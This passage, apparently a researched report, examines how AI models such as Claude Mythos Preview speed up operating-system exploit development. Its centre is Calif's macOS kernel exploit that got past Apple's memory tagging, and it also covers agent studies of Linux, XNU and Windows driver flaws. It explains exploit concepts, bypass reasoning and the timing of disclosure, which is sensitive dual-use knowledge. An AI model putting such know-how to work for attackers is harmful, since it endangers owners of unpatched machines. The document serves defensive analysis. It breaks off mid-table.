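# AI-accelerated exploit development and the cost of attacking widely used operating systems

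## Operating-system exploits and what goes into making one

An operating system is the software that runs a computer's hardware and controls what every other program on it may do. Most desktop computers run Microsoft's Windows or Apple's macOS. Most servers run Linux, and some servers and network devices run FreeBSD, both of which anyone may copy and change. All four systems contain programming mistakes, and a few let an outsider take over the machine. Turning such a mistake into a working break-in tool, called an exploit, has long been slow work for a small number of experts. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system when a user directed it to. That spring the security firm Calif used the same model to build an exploit that gives full control of a Mac in about five days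 of work.

### Flaws, exploits and root

*Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a stated or unstated security policy. This can include careless configuration. For operating systems, it is enough to define a vulnerability as a software flaw that someone can use to make the software do what its security rules forbid. Suppose a photo viewer reads a picture's size from the picture file without checking that it is correct. A file that gives a false size may crash the viewer. The flaw can remain for years without causing harm if nobody sends the viewer such a file.

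An exploit is a program or input that uses one or more vulnerabilities to do something the system is supposed to prevent. An exploit for the photo viewer would be a picture file crafted to make the viewer run the attacker's commands instead of crashing.

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, hardware and every program's permissions. When someone saves a letter in a text editor, the kernel checks that the user is allowed to write to that folder, then writes the file to the disk. On macOS, Linux and similar systems, root is the account that is allowed to do almost anything on the machine. Attackers value kernel flaws because the kernel enforces permissions, so whoever controls it can usually get root as well.

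Local privilege escalation means gaining root access from an ordinary account or program already on the machine. For example, a free game that a child downloads on the family computer could run under the child's limited account and exploit a kernel flaw to read the parents' tax files. A remote exploit works over a network. For example, an attacker abroad could take over an office file server by sending it malformed requests, without anyone in the office clicking on anything. If the attacker needs no valid login, the exploit is pre-authentication.

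An attacker can use a local exploit only after gaining a foothold on the machine, such as through a malicious download, a stolen password or a separate vulnerability in the browser. An exploit chain uses several vulnerabilities one after another because no single one is enough. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of flaws that attackers exploited before a fix existed, describes several chains from 2025 that used three or more vulnerabilities.

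### Memory corruption, logic errors and mitigations

Most of the flaws that matter for operating systems fall into two broad kinds, one of which is memory corruption. *Deep Learning-based Binary Analysis for Vulnerability Detection in x86-64 Machine Code* (2026) defines it as an unintended change to the contents of memory caused by a programming error. The textbook case is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a reserved stretch of memory than fits there, and the surplus overwrites whatever lies next to it. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using a stretch of memory after releasing it, even though something else may now occupy it. Such errors are common in C, the language of most kernel code, because C leaves memory management to the programmer.

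In a logic error, the program runs as written and its memory is undamaged, but the code itself is wrong. For example, a system service that carries out commands for administrators might fail, on one rarely used path, to check that the person asking is an administrator. Charrier and colleagues note that vendors find flaws in a system's intended logic harder to detect because the software is behaving as designed.

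How common each kind is depends on the sample. *What Do They Fix?* (2025) examined 69 public exploits for Linux and Android dating from 2020 onwards. Of these, 38 relied on use-after-free, 24 on reading or writing outside the bounds of a stretch of memory, and 7 on something else. The first two kinds are both memory corruption and make up about 90% of the sample. Charrier and colleagues put memory corruption at roughly 35% of the vulnerabilities in their 2025 count, but that count includes a great deal of business software and network equipment, where simpler attacks often work. The 69 exploits, in turn, are only those that somebody chose to publish. For kernels, the higher figure is probably more accurate.

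A mitigation is a general defence that makes vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them. Most mitigations target memory corruption. One of the oldest loads a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses each time it starts, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know which addresses to overwrite. Another puts a secret value next to sensitive data and halts the program if the value changes. Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), on its A19 and M5 chips, moves part of this checking into hardware.

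These defences do almost nothing against logic errors, because such errors don't corrupt memory. In *HAVE*, Sammartino and Pasquini (2026) measured the difference by running known exploits repeatedly against machines that they restored to a clean state before each attempt. A memory flaw with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 was almost useless to an attacker when the usual mitigations were on, and trivial to exploit when they were off. A flaw that let an attacker insert commands into a program's input scored only 7.2 but stayed exploitable regardless of the memory defences. When they replaced severity scores with measured success rates in a simulated network, the estimated chance of an intruder reaching the target fell by 38.2% in cases like the first flaw and rose by 132.4% in cases like the second. The experiment covered only four classes of flaw and two production programs, but it suggests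 that a severity score alone is not a reliable measure of danger.

Mitigations make memory corruption harder to exploit, but skilled attackers keep getting past them, as *CodeMechanic* (2026) observes. The goal is still a permanent repair, which takes time to produce and test. In *ExploitGym*, a test of how well AI agents build exploits, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) switched standard defences on and off for the same vulnerabilities. With the defences on, the agents succeeded much less often, though still sometimes. The more thorough remedy is to avoid creating the flaws in the first place. *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends programming languages with built-in safeguards against memory errors, though this does little for the C code already running.

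### From a flaw to an attack, and from a report to an installed fix

An attacker starts by finding a vulnerability, either by reading code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. The attacker then confirms the vulnerability by checking whether the crash recurs and whether someone without special permissions can cause it. The next step is to write an exploit that works reliably, since a failed attempt on a kernel tends to crash the machine and alert its owner. Finally, the attacker must deliver the exploit to a target and profit from it through ransom, theft, spying or resale.

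Building the exploit has been the bottleneck. Wang and colleagues write that a vulnerability "is not yet an attack". They describe a builder who starts with something small, perhaps a few bytes written in the wrong place, then gains the ability to read and write memory at will, and finally runs code with privileges it should not have. Each mitigation needs a separate bypass. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) adds that the builder must understand the target as part of a larger system, which is why the work stayed manual for so long.

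Defense also starts with the discovery of a flaw. In the sequence CERT/CC sets out, the researcher who finds the flaw reports it to the vendor, the vendor checks the report and ranks it against others, someone develops and tests a fix, the vendor tells the public, and the owners of machines install the fix. Because public disclosure comes before installation, attackers can learn of the flaw while most machines still have it.

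AI speeds up some of these steps far more than others. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to scout victims, deceive people into granting access, write basic malware and sort stolen data. It expected the most significant development to come from vulnerability research and exploit development. It also thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, though that judgement predates the 2026 models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the ability of Mythos Preview, their own company's model, to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

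AI agents are models that run tools, read the results and continue over many steps. Exploit building plausibly suits them because, as *Rising From the Ashes* points out, a working exploit is hard to construct but easy to check. Wang and colleagues did the main check with a secret value that only code with forbidden privileges could read, so an agent that returned it had broken in. An agent can therefore fail hundreds of times and still get an unambiguous signal when it succeeds. Few security tasks have such a clear test. A proposed fix, for instance, is harder to check because it has to close the hole without breaking anything else.

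Exploits are only one way into an organisation, and many intruders will go on using stolen passwords however cheap exploits become. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that the telecoms company Verizon found exploitation of vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches, abuse of login credentials in 22% and phishing in 16%. It also cites the security firm Mandiant, which sees a different set of victims and identified exploitation as the first way in for 33% of them.

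### Zero-days, N-days and the exposure window

A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix is yet available. An N-day exploit targets a vulnerability that already has a fix, and it works against machines whose owners have not installed the fix. A machine's exposure window is the time from when a working exploit exists to when the fix is installed on that machine.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | An attacker finds a vulnerability in a kernel |
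| 9 March | The attacker has a working exploit |
| 20 March | A researcher finds the same flaw and reports it to the vendor |
| 14 April | The vendor releases a fix and describes the flaw in public |
| 16 April | A second attacker, who has studied the fix, also has an exploit |
| 21 April | The owner of a laptop installs the fix |
| 30 June | A hospital installs the fix on its workstations |

The flaw is a zero-day until 14 April, and only the first attacker can use it. After that date, every exploit for it is an N-day exploit. The laptop's exposure window is 43 days, from 9 March to 21 April, and the hospital's is 113 days. The second attacker threatens the laptop for 5 of those days and the hospital for 75. If the second attacker had needed a month to study the fix instead of two days, the laptop would have been patched before that exploit was ready. Faster exploit building therefore does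 the most damage to people who install fixes fairly promptly, which used to be soon enough.

Sources define these terms differently, so their counts differ. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three common meanings of "zero-day exploit": one that appears before the vendor knows of the flaw, before a fix exists, or before the public knows of the flaw. In the example, an exploit finished on 1 April would meet the second and third definitions but not the first. Charrier and colleagues count a flaw only if someone used it maliciously before a fix was public. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, uses the term "vulnerability window" for a period that opens when someone publishes the vulnerability, whether or not an exploit exists. That window excludes the five weeks in which the first attacker had a private exploit.

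The period before a fix is published may be less safe than the table suggests. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer who knew only roughly what a security problem was about, used AI agents to investigate it, and had the exploit well before the public fix. This is one person's experience with one bug, but open-source projects often prepare fixes under embargo, and a few informative hints could now be enough for someone to develop an exploit before the embargo ends.

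### Why widely used systems attract the effort

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains that studying a program, constructing the exploit and testing it are largely fixed costs, which hardly change with the number of people who use the program. If the fixed cost is *F* and delivery to each of *N* machines costs *c*, the cost per machine is *F*/*N* + *c*. For example, 800 hours of expert work comes to an hour per machine over 800 machines, and less than half a second per machine over 8 million. Attackers therefore concentrate on software that many people run. Operating systems accounted for 39 of the 90 zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted in 2025, more than any other category of product.

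*Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) proposes a formula for the same idea. It multiplies how common a type of flaw is by the software's share of machines and by the probability that someone exploits the flaw. Its example treats a rare type (0.01% of flaws) in software on half of all machines as far more dangerous than the most common type (30%) in software on 0.1% of them. But if both flaws are equally likely to be exploited, the formula gives the second a score six times as high as the first. The example's ranking holds only if attackers are more than six times as likely to exploit the flaw in the popular software, which the fixed-cost argument gives good reason to expect.

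A lower fixed cost, *F*, makes an exploit for Windows or Linux cheaper, but it may matter more for obscure software that was never worth an expert's time. Zhuo and colleagues expect much of the new danger there. Defenders also have a fixed cost. A vendor writes a fix once and it can protect every machine that runs the system, although someone still has to install it on each one.

### Dual use

A vendor might have a thousand crash reports and only enough engineers to handle fifty this month. It will prioritize a report that includes a working exploit, because the exploit proves that the flaw is not harmless. Wang and colleagues call exploitation inherently dual-use because defenders also need it to judge severity, decide what to fix first and test whether a mitigation holds. A researcher who proves that a kernel flaw gives root access has built an exploit that an attacker could use. Defensive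 and malicious use differ in who holds the exploit, whose machine they run it on and whether the vendor is told first.

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos Preview for defence, it argued that the skills an attacker could abuse in such a model also help defenders find and repair flaws in important software. Zhuo and colleagues go further and argue that defenders must build their own attacking agents, confined to audited test environments, because refusals and filters cannot restrain someone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Their case is strong on the limits of filters but weaker on the risk of theft, since an agent good enough to predict real attacks would be worth stealing.

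A tool that attackers and defenders can both use may still help one side more. An attacker needs only one exploit that works on unpatched machines, while a defender needs to get the fix onto all of them. Does AI make the whole attack cheaper, or only building the exploit? And whose costs fall most?

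## The macOS exploit built in about five days

Calif's macOS exploit is evidence mainly about how much work it takes to build an exploit, because it beat Memory Integrity Enforcement, a defence Apple spent five years developing to make that work harder. Three researchers at Calif got past it in about a week, with help from Mythos Preview. Calif has published too little to establish how much of that speed came from the model.

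### Calif's account

Calif was one of a handful of technology companies that Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to TechRadar's *'This work is a glimpse of what is coming'*. In its post announcing the exploit, Calif writes that Bruce Dang found the vulnerabilities on 25 April, Dion Blazakis joined the company on 27 April, Josh Maine built the tooling, and they had a working exploit by 1 May. Those dates span six days, but in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge*, Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) put the time from discovery to a polished exploit at about five days.

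The exploit is a local privilege escalation that ends with a root shell, a command prompt with root privileges. Calif ran it on macOS 26.4.1 on a real M5 Mac with the kernel's MIE protection enabled. To the company's knowledge, it was the first public macOS kernel exploit on hardware with MIE.

In the week of 11 May, Calif's researchers took a printed report to Apple's headquarters in Cupertino. They wanted to hand it over in person because a flood of submissions had recently buried some other researchers' reports. On 14 May they announced the exploit with a video but no technical details, and said a 55-page report would follow once Apple shipped a fix. Apple released macOS 26.6 with the fixes on 27 July, and the three researchers publicly described the two vulnerabilities the same day.

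### The two vulnerabilities and a third that was not involved

Both vulnerabilities were in the parts of macOS that let a Mac use files stored on another computer. One was a type confusion, which let a malicious file server make the kernel treat one kind of data as another. The other was a leak of uninitialised kernel memory, in which the kernel could give a program memory that it had never filled and that still held old data.

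Some coverage named the wrong vulnerability. Three CVE numbers, which identify individual vulnerabilities, are associated with Calif's work that spring.

| Number | Flaw | Fixed in | Part of the exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-28952 | Integer overflow in the kernel | macOS 26.5, 11 May | No |
| CVE-2026-64704 | Type confusion in the SMB file-sharing component | macOS 26.6, 27 July | Yes |
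| CVE-2026-64699 | Leak of uninitialised memory in the WebDAV file-sharing component | macOS 26.6, 27 July | Yes |

macOS 26.5 did not fix the exploit, though it was easy to think it did. Apple released it three days before Calif's announcement. Its security notes, reproduced on the Full Disclosure mailing list, credit Calif, "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research", with finding an integer overflow, a calculation whose result is too large for the space allotted to it. Private DevOps, a company blog, took this to be the fix for the exploit and advised M5 owners to install 26.5 or later. But Calif had handed over its report only that week, and its announcement described the fix as still to come. On 23 May, ironPeak's *Pardon MIE?* (2026), a security researcher's analysis of the 26.5 fix, stated that the exploit used different bugs. Blazakis and colleagues confirmed this in July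 when they gave the other two numbers. Macs updated to 26.5 remained vulnerable for another 77 days.

### How Memory Integrity Enforcement works

MIE relies on memory tagging. A program accesses memory through a pointer, a value that holds the memory's address. When the system allocates a block of memory, it gives the block a secret tag and puts the same tag in the pointer. The chip compares the two tags whenever the program uses the pointer. If they differ, the chip blocks the access, and the operating system can shut the program down.

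Suppose three neighbouring stretches of memory have the tags 4, 9 and 2. A program whose pointer has the tag 9 may read and write the middle one. If it writes past the end into the stretch tagged 2, the chip stops it, which blocks a buffer overflow. To block use-after-free, the system changes the tag when it reuses memory. If the middle stretch's tag changes from 9 to 5, an old pointer tagged 9 no longer works. An attacker can't find the right tag by trial and error because, as ironPeak notes, the first wrong guess ends the process.

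Arm, which designs the chip architecture that Apple uses, published the original specification in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. Apple's September 2025 description of the system, *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, explains why that version was too weak to serve as a defence. In one mode, the chip reported a mismatch late, which left an attacker a moment to act. The hardware also did not check access to untagged memory. Apple worked with Arm on a stronger version, which Arm released in 2022. Apple's chips always check at the moment of access.

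Checking tags slows a machine down, so Apple uses them only where faster protections aren't enough. The first layer of protection is the allocator, the code that assigns memory. It groups data by type, which makes it hard for an attacker to get one type of data into a place where the kernel expects another. On iPhones, however, this grouping works in blocks of 16 kilobytes, which is too coarse to separate small items within the same group, so Apple protects those items with tags.

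Memory tagging depends on attackers not knowing the tags. Modern chips save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early, and when a guess is wrong, small differences in timing can reveal secrets. Researchers had already used this to get around memory tagging on Google's Pixel phones. Apple says it designed its chips so that tags don't affect this guessing, and that its software frequently reseeds the random number generator that picks the tags.

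Apple's own attack team tried to break MIE from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulation and finally on prototype hardware. The team tried to adapt real exploit chains from earlier attacks, then tried newer vulnerabilities that it thought were most likely to survive. It could not rebuild any of the chains. When a vendor fixes one memory-corruption bug, attackers can usually replace it with another, but MIE blocked so many steps that swapping in new bugs did not help.

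Apple concluded from this that MIE would make exploit chains "significantly more expensive and difficult to develop and maintain". It was thinking mainly of companies that sell spyware to governments, whose exploit chains cost millions of dollars and target a small number of people. It acknowledged that no security is perfect and that some bugs survive, such as an overflow that stays inside a single stretch of memory with one tag. But it called such bugs extremely rare and said that even fewer would lead to a complete exploit.

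Those tests were serious, but Apple chose them, and they show only that one team failed to get known attacks and selected bugs past the system. The tests could not rule out an approach the team had not thought of. Apple's account is also mostly about iPhones, whereas Calif attacked a Mac.

### Why a data-only exploit can survive

Calif describes its exploit as data-only. Many kernel exploits corrupt a pointer to make the kernel run instructions the attacker has chosen. A data-only exploit instead changes information the kernel uses to make decisions, and leaves the kernel's instructions and the order in which they run unchanged. For example, the kernel records which user each running program belongs to, and the number 0 in that record means root. If an attacker could change a program's number from 501 to 0, the kernel would treat that program as root from then on. Apple gives this record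 extra protection, so a real exploit has to take a less direct route.

Memory tagging can miss such a change because the chip checks only that two tags match, not whether the kernel should be making the change. If an attacker tricks a legitimate part of the kernel into making the change through a pointer with the right tag, the chip allows the access.

The vulnerability that Apple fixed in macOS 26.5 illustrates this, although it was not part of Calif's chain. According to ironPeak's reading of the fix, the mistake was in the one kernel function that Apple trusts to edit the locked records. An attacker who exploited it would be using an authorised function with the correct tag, so none of MIE's protections would have been triggered. ironPeak expects exploit builders to concentrate on trusted functions like this one as tagging covers more of the memory around them.

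Apple writes that both its allocators and its tags depend on keeping the kernel's internal data hidden from ordinary programs. A vulnerability that leaks kernel memory may therefore weaken the defence before the attacker has altered anything.

In July, Blazakis and colleagues described the two vulnerabilities but withheld the techniques that use them to gain root access, so readers cannot yet tell exactly which part of MIE failed. They called the pair "especially, though not uniquely, powerful" against a modern Apple kernel. If they are right, other combinations would work too, and bugs that remain exploitable under MIE may be more common than Apple hoped.

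### What the model did and what the experts did

Calif says Mythos Preview helped identify the bugs and assisted throughout the development of the exploit. According to the company, the model found the bugs quickly because they belong to known classes, and once it has learned how to attack a class of problems, it can attack nearly any problem in that class. MIE was new, however, and Calif thought a model working alone could have trouble bypassing it, so human experts helped with that part.

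The experts therefore seem to have done much of the work of getting past MIE, but nobody outside the team can tell how much. "Assisted throughout" could mean that the model wrote test programs, or that it came up with the decisive idea. It is also unclear who found the bugs, because Calif's post first credits Dang and later Mythos. Dang was probably directing the model at the time, which would make both statements true.

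The credits in Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026) do not quite resolve this. Apple credits the type confusion to Calif "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" (Claude is Anthropic's family of models). It credits the memory leak to Dang alone, but credits a third bug, in the same component as the leak, to Dang together with Claude. Perhaps Dang found the leak without the model, or someone may have filled in the forms differently.

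Blazakis and colleagues planned to present the whole exploit at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and to publish the complete technical report afterwards. By mid-November, the report was not among the ten Apple write-ups listed on Calif's website (Calif, 2026). The two posts about the exploit do not include the hours worked, the number of times the team ran the model or what it cost to run.

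Based on the dates, the three named researchers spent at most about 19 person-days on the exploit, which assumes that Dang and Maine worked every day from 25 April to 1 May and Blazakis every day from 27 April. This excludes the work of anyone else at Calif who may have helped, and the cost of the model, which is unknown. Even so, 19 days of expert work is little time for an exploit that defeats a mitigation of this kind, if one starts with the right bugs and the right people.

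### What the five days leave out

The count starts when the bugs were discovered, so it leaves out the search for them and everything the team had learned before. Calif says it had already been exploring how AI could help build exploits that work under memory tagging. Its write-ups also show that it had recently done a lot of work on Apple's software. On 27 March it published a study of security fixes Apple had shipped without disclosing them. On 15 April it described how Claude had helped it take apart an iPhone browser exploit and adapt it to a Mac, and on 22 April, three days before Dang's discovery, it published an analysis of another Apple kernel bug. A team without this background would almost certainly have needed longer.

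Luck matters too, since Calif calls the attack path an accidental discovery. A company is also likely to publicise the week that produced a result and not the weeks that led nowhere. Calif's real goal seems to have been the iPhone. It demonstrated a series of iPhone attacks at a conference in Paris on 16 October, nearly six months after Dang's discovery, and announced in *iPhone* (2026) that the team had now hacked "what we'd set out to hack". Comparing the two timelines is unfair in one respect, because at least one of the iPhone attacks started from outside the device, with a single click in the messaging app Signal, and this is harder than starting from an account on the machine. It is also not known how much of the six months the team spent on the iPhone. Still, five days is a poor guide to how long it typically takes to break into a chosen Apple device.

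The most serious gap is the lack of a control group. If the same three people would have needed six weeks without Mythos Preview, the model cut the time by more than four fifths, but if they would have needed eight days, it made little difference. Calif offers no estimate, and the exploit itself is consistent with either figure. There is also no comparison with how long the team would have needed to exploit the same two bugs on a Mac without MIE. Sammartino and Pasquini made this kind of comparison for older mitigations by switching them on and off. Without such a comparison, the result shows that MIE failed to stop this exploit, but not how much work it added.

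The challenge in Calif's July post could still provide some of the missing evidence. It invited humans, AI systems and mixed teams to build their own exploit from the same two bugs. Entrants start with the bugs, so their results bear only on the second half of the work, building the exploit, for which Calif says it needed experts. One early entrant, Suiche (2026), spent five days on the challenge with the Chinese model Kimi K3 and got partial control of kernel memory but no stable root exploit (*Calif MIE, Part I*).

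Finding the bugs may have been easier than exploiting them. Apple credits the type confusion to four individuals or teams besides Calif, including two researchers from Cisco's security group Talos. Apple's notes do not show who used AI or when each party reported the bug, but if five parties found it before Apple fixed it, a hostile one could have too. Calif probably stood out less for finding the type confusion than for being able to exploit it. Apple credits the leak to Calif alone, however.

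An attacker might not choose this exploit. It is local, so the attacker needs a foothold on the Mac first, and Blazakis and colleagues write that it is "not necessarily the easiest path" to root. Apple's notes for macOS 26.6 support this, since the same update fixed seven other vulnerabilities that, according to Apple, could let an app gain root privileges. Apple attributes them to faulty permissions, mishandled file paths, an injection flaw and operations that could happen in the wrong order. It does not describe any of them as memory corruption, so MIE would probably not have stopped them. In August, Calif also announced two remote exploits that gave it root on a Mac without a login, and said they had taken four hours.

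An attacker who only wants root on a Mac may therefore be able to avoid MIE. The exploit is better evidence of how well the strongest mitigations work than of the cheapest way to attack a Mac.

### How people read the result

Calif presented its work as an early sign of what AI will do to computer security. The company noted that Apple had designed MIE before models like Mythos Preview existed, and argued that as AI systems find more vulnerabilities, some are bound to get past even the best mitigations. It also thought that AI now lets small teams do what used to require whole organisations. Calif has an interest in these conclusions because it sells security services and was among the first companies to get the model. In fairness to Apple, though, it said that MIE "was never meant to be hacker-proof".

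Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) was more reserved. It criticized the Wall Street Journal's story on the announcement as heavy on hyperbole, with almost no technical detail, and identified the achievement as bypassing MIE. That seems right, since researchers had built macOS kernel exploits before, but none that worked on this hardware.

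In a reader comment on Bruce Schneier's security blog, Rontea (2026) took a view closer to Calif's. Rontea argued that Apple had designed MIE for a time before AI attackers, and that mitigations can slow attackers down but will not stop them.

TechRadar's report contrasted the five years Apple spent on MIE with the five days Calif needed to get past it, but the two efforts produced different things. Apple built a defence that covers the kernel and dozens of other programs on every device with the right chip, and it continues to work against new memory-corruption bugs. Calif built one exploit, which stopped working on every Mac that installed macOS 26.6. A fairer test would be whether teams like Calif can keep finding new ways past MIE faster than Apple closes them.

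In late October, iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reported that researchers had got past MIE on an iPhone and that Apple had responded with an update. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*, describes a video of 3 November in which Calif attacked an iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode on. Apple offers this optional setting to people at particular risk, such as journalists and politicians. The attack still worked after a later update to iOS 27.2. These cases make it less likely that the May exploit was a fluke. They are weaker evidence about AI's contribution, because a team as skilled as Calif might have managed some of this without it.

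### Six days to build, 93 days to fix

Apple released the fix in macOS 26.6 on 27 July, 93 days after Dang's discovery on 25 April. That is more than fifteen times the six days the exploit took. About ten days passed between the finished exploit and the meeting in Cupertino, so Apple had the report for roughly eleven weeks before the release. It may also have learned of the type confusion from one of the other finders, before or after that meeting.

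Writing the corrected code was probably a small part of those eleven weeks. ironPeak compared the kernel before and after Apple's fix for the integer overflow in macOS 26.5 and found that the affected function had grown from 114 to 116 instructions. Calif had to make its exploit work only once, on a Mac of its choice, while a vendor must also confirm the problem, look for similar mistakes elsewhere, test the change on all the machines it supports and fit it into a release.

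Apple also had many other vulnerabilities to fix. Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Apple Security Update Review* (2026) counted 210 in that month's releases for all of Apple's systems, up from 37 the month before. Apple had already released some of the fixes planned for version 26.6 ahead of schedule, on 29 June, according to Mendes's *Apple accelerates security updates in response to AI-powered hacking risks* (2026). But the fixes for Calif's two bugs came only with 26.6, so either Apple did not consider them the most urgent or they were not ready.

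A working exploit existed for 87 days before any Mac owner could install the fix. This seems to have done no harm, since Calif kept the exploit private and Apple mentioned no attacks in its entries for the two bugs. But the outcome depended on who built the exploit first. A criminal group would not have taken it to Apple, and Apple might have learned of the type confusion only from one of the other finders, with no sign that anyone could use it to gain root access.

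Apple's notes also gave Mac owners little reason to hurry. Apple wrote that the type confusion may let an app cause "unexpected system termination" (a crash) and that the leak may let an app disclose kernel memory. These two entries, in a list of well over a hundred, don't indicate that the bugs had together given someone root on Apple's best-protected Macs. On the day the update came out, Calif published a detailed description of both bugs and invited anyone to build an exploit from them. Owners who delayed the update were then relying on no attacker doing so.

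## How AI agents find vulnerabilities and build exploits

Three experts and a model built the Mac exploit together, so it is weak evidence of what the model could have done alone. More informative studies from 2026 either gave an agent a short instruction and left it to work, or gave several models the same vulnerabilities and counted how many each could exploit. The agents were far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. How many they exploited depended heavily on the model, the time it had and whether it could choose its own target.

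### Choosing code and suspecting a flaw

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers use Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code in a container, a closed environment with no internet access, and ask the agent to find a security vulnerability. The agent looks for possible flaws in the code and runs the program to check them. For more detail, it can use a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program while it runs. It then either reports that it found nothing or submits a bug report with an input that demonstrates the flaw. Another copy of the model checks whether the bug is real and important enough to pass on.

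The agents first have to decide where to look. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines of code, and an attacker can influence only some of them. Anthropic's researchers therefore have the model rate every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that interprets data from the internet or checks logins gets a 5. The agents start with the highest-rated files, and each gets a different file so that they don't all report the same bug.

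A group at Arizona State University worked in a similar way on the Linux kernel, on Windows drivers (the programs Windows uses to operate devices and some of its own services) and on XNU, the kernel of macOS and iOS. For XNU, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026, *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*) listed parts of the kernel and types of flaw, then had agents look for each type in each part. One agent found a reversed length check. According to the comment above it, the code should reuse a piece of memory if it was large enough, but the code reused it when it was too small. Apple shipped this mistake in September 2023 and fixed it in March 2026. The mistake is easy to see once someone points to the right lines, but few people read such code closely, while an agent can read all of it.

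Windows drivers were harder because Microsoft doesn't publish their source code. The group first used a decompiler, which turns a finished program into something like source code. The agents' guesses improved when the decompiler recovered the correct data types and when a model gave the functions meaningful names. The agents also did better when they worked out what a driver was for, and what could go wrong in such a driver, before reading the details. Otherwise they tended to fixate on patterns that appear in all decompiled code.

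Most of the agents' guesses about vulnerabilities are wrong, however. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), Heelan describes giving OpenAI's o3 model part of the Linux kernel's file-sharing code to read, without any tools to run it. The model found a flaw that Heelan already knew about in 8 of 100 runs when given about 3,300 lines of code, but in only 1 of 100 when given about 12,000. It also found a new vulnerability in the larger set of code, but Heelan put the ratio of useful to useless output at about 1 to 50. A year later, with much stronger models, Bajaj and colleagues still found that most of the agents' suspicions about Windows drivers were false.

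### Reproducing the fault

An agent's false guesses matter less if it can test them easily, as it often can for memory corruption. Developers can build a program so that it stops and reports the first forbidden memory access. Anthropic's researchers used such a build to test for bugs in Firefox. They reported 112 found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Firefox's makers confirmed all of them. Bajaj and colleagues tested their XNU findings on a similar build of Apple's kernel.

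Agents also save time by writing the tests for suspected flaws. One flaw in XNU involved a complicated network protocol, and existing software was too rigid to send the unusual messages needed to test it. The agent wrote its own version of one side of the protocol and confirmed the flaw, which had been in the kernel for more than ten years. A human could have done the same, but might not have spent days testing a suspicion.

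Windows drivers are difficult to run in isolation, so the Arizona group used symbolic execution, which calculates whether any input could reach a piece of code and cause the suspected fault. This ruled out many false positives, such as cases where a length check in another function already prevented the fault. The group also had the agents propose a specific input to trigger each flaw, but this rarely worked. A human still had to review the remaining suspected flaws.

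Logic errors are harder to confirm because the program never makes a forbidden memory access. Carlini and colleagues say their near-perfect check doesn't work for these errors, although they consider Mythos Preview reliable at noticing when code does something its designers didn't intend. The Arizona group's results with web applications give reason for caution. Its agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a working demonstration, but many were false. Some existed only in the test setup, and others required access that no outsider would have.

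### What the searches turned up

The oldest bug that Anthropic has described from this work was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which has a strong reputation for security. It let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The agents found it in a series of about a thousand runs that also produced several dozen other findings. In FreeBSD, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw that gives an outsider root access. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, it found a 16-year-old flaw that years of heavy fuzzing had missed, though Carlini and colleagues doubt it would be easy to exploit.

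After several thousand scans, the model had found many Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them. It did write local exploits that gave an ordinary user root access. In nearly a dozen cases it chained two to four vulnerabilities, for example using one to learn where the kernel keeps its data and another to change that data. A few weeks earlier, Nicholas Carlini had reported several "remotely exploitable" Linux flaws in a talk, one of them 23 years old, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. If these are the same sort of flaw as the network flaws the model found, "exploitable" meant only that an attacker could reach them.

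Much of this depends on Anthropic's own claims. In April, vendors had fixed fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found, so Anthropic withheld the rest, along with its exploits for most other major operating systems. It instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the reports, which will let it prove later that it had the documents in April, but not that their contents are correct. Anthropic also paid outside experts to review 198 of the reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. That supports the claim that most of the findings are real, but it isn't evidence that the model could exploit them.

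The Arizona group found around 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel using models that anyone could buy, mainly Claude Opus 4.6. More than 20 of the crashes already have CVE numbers. Large-scale discovery therefore did not depend on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to only a few organisations.

### AI's part in three Linux root bugs

Between 29 April and 13 May 2026, researchers disclosed three new ways for an ordinary user to gain root access on Linux. All three let the user change the kernel's in-memory copy of a file, even without permission to change the file itself, but AI's role in them varied.

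| Name | Disclosed | Credited to | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
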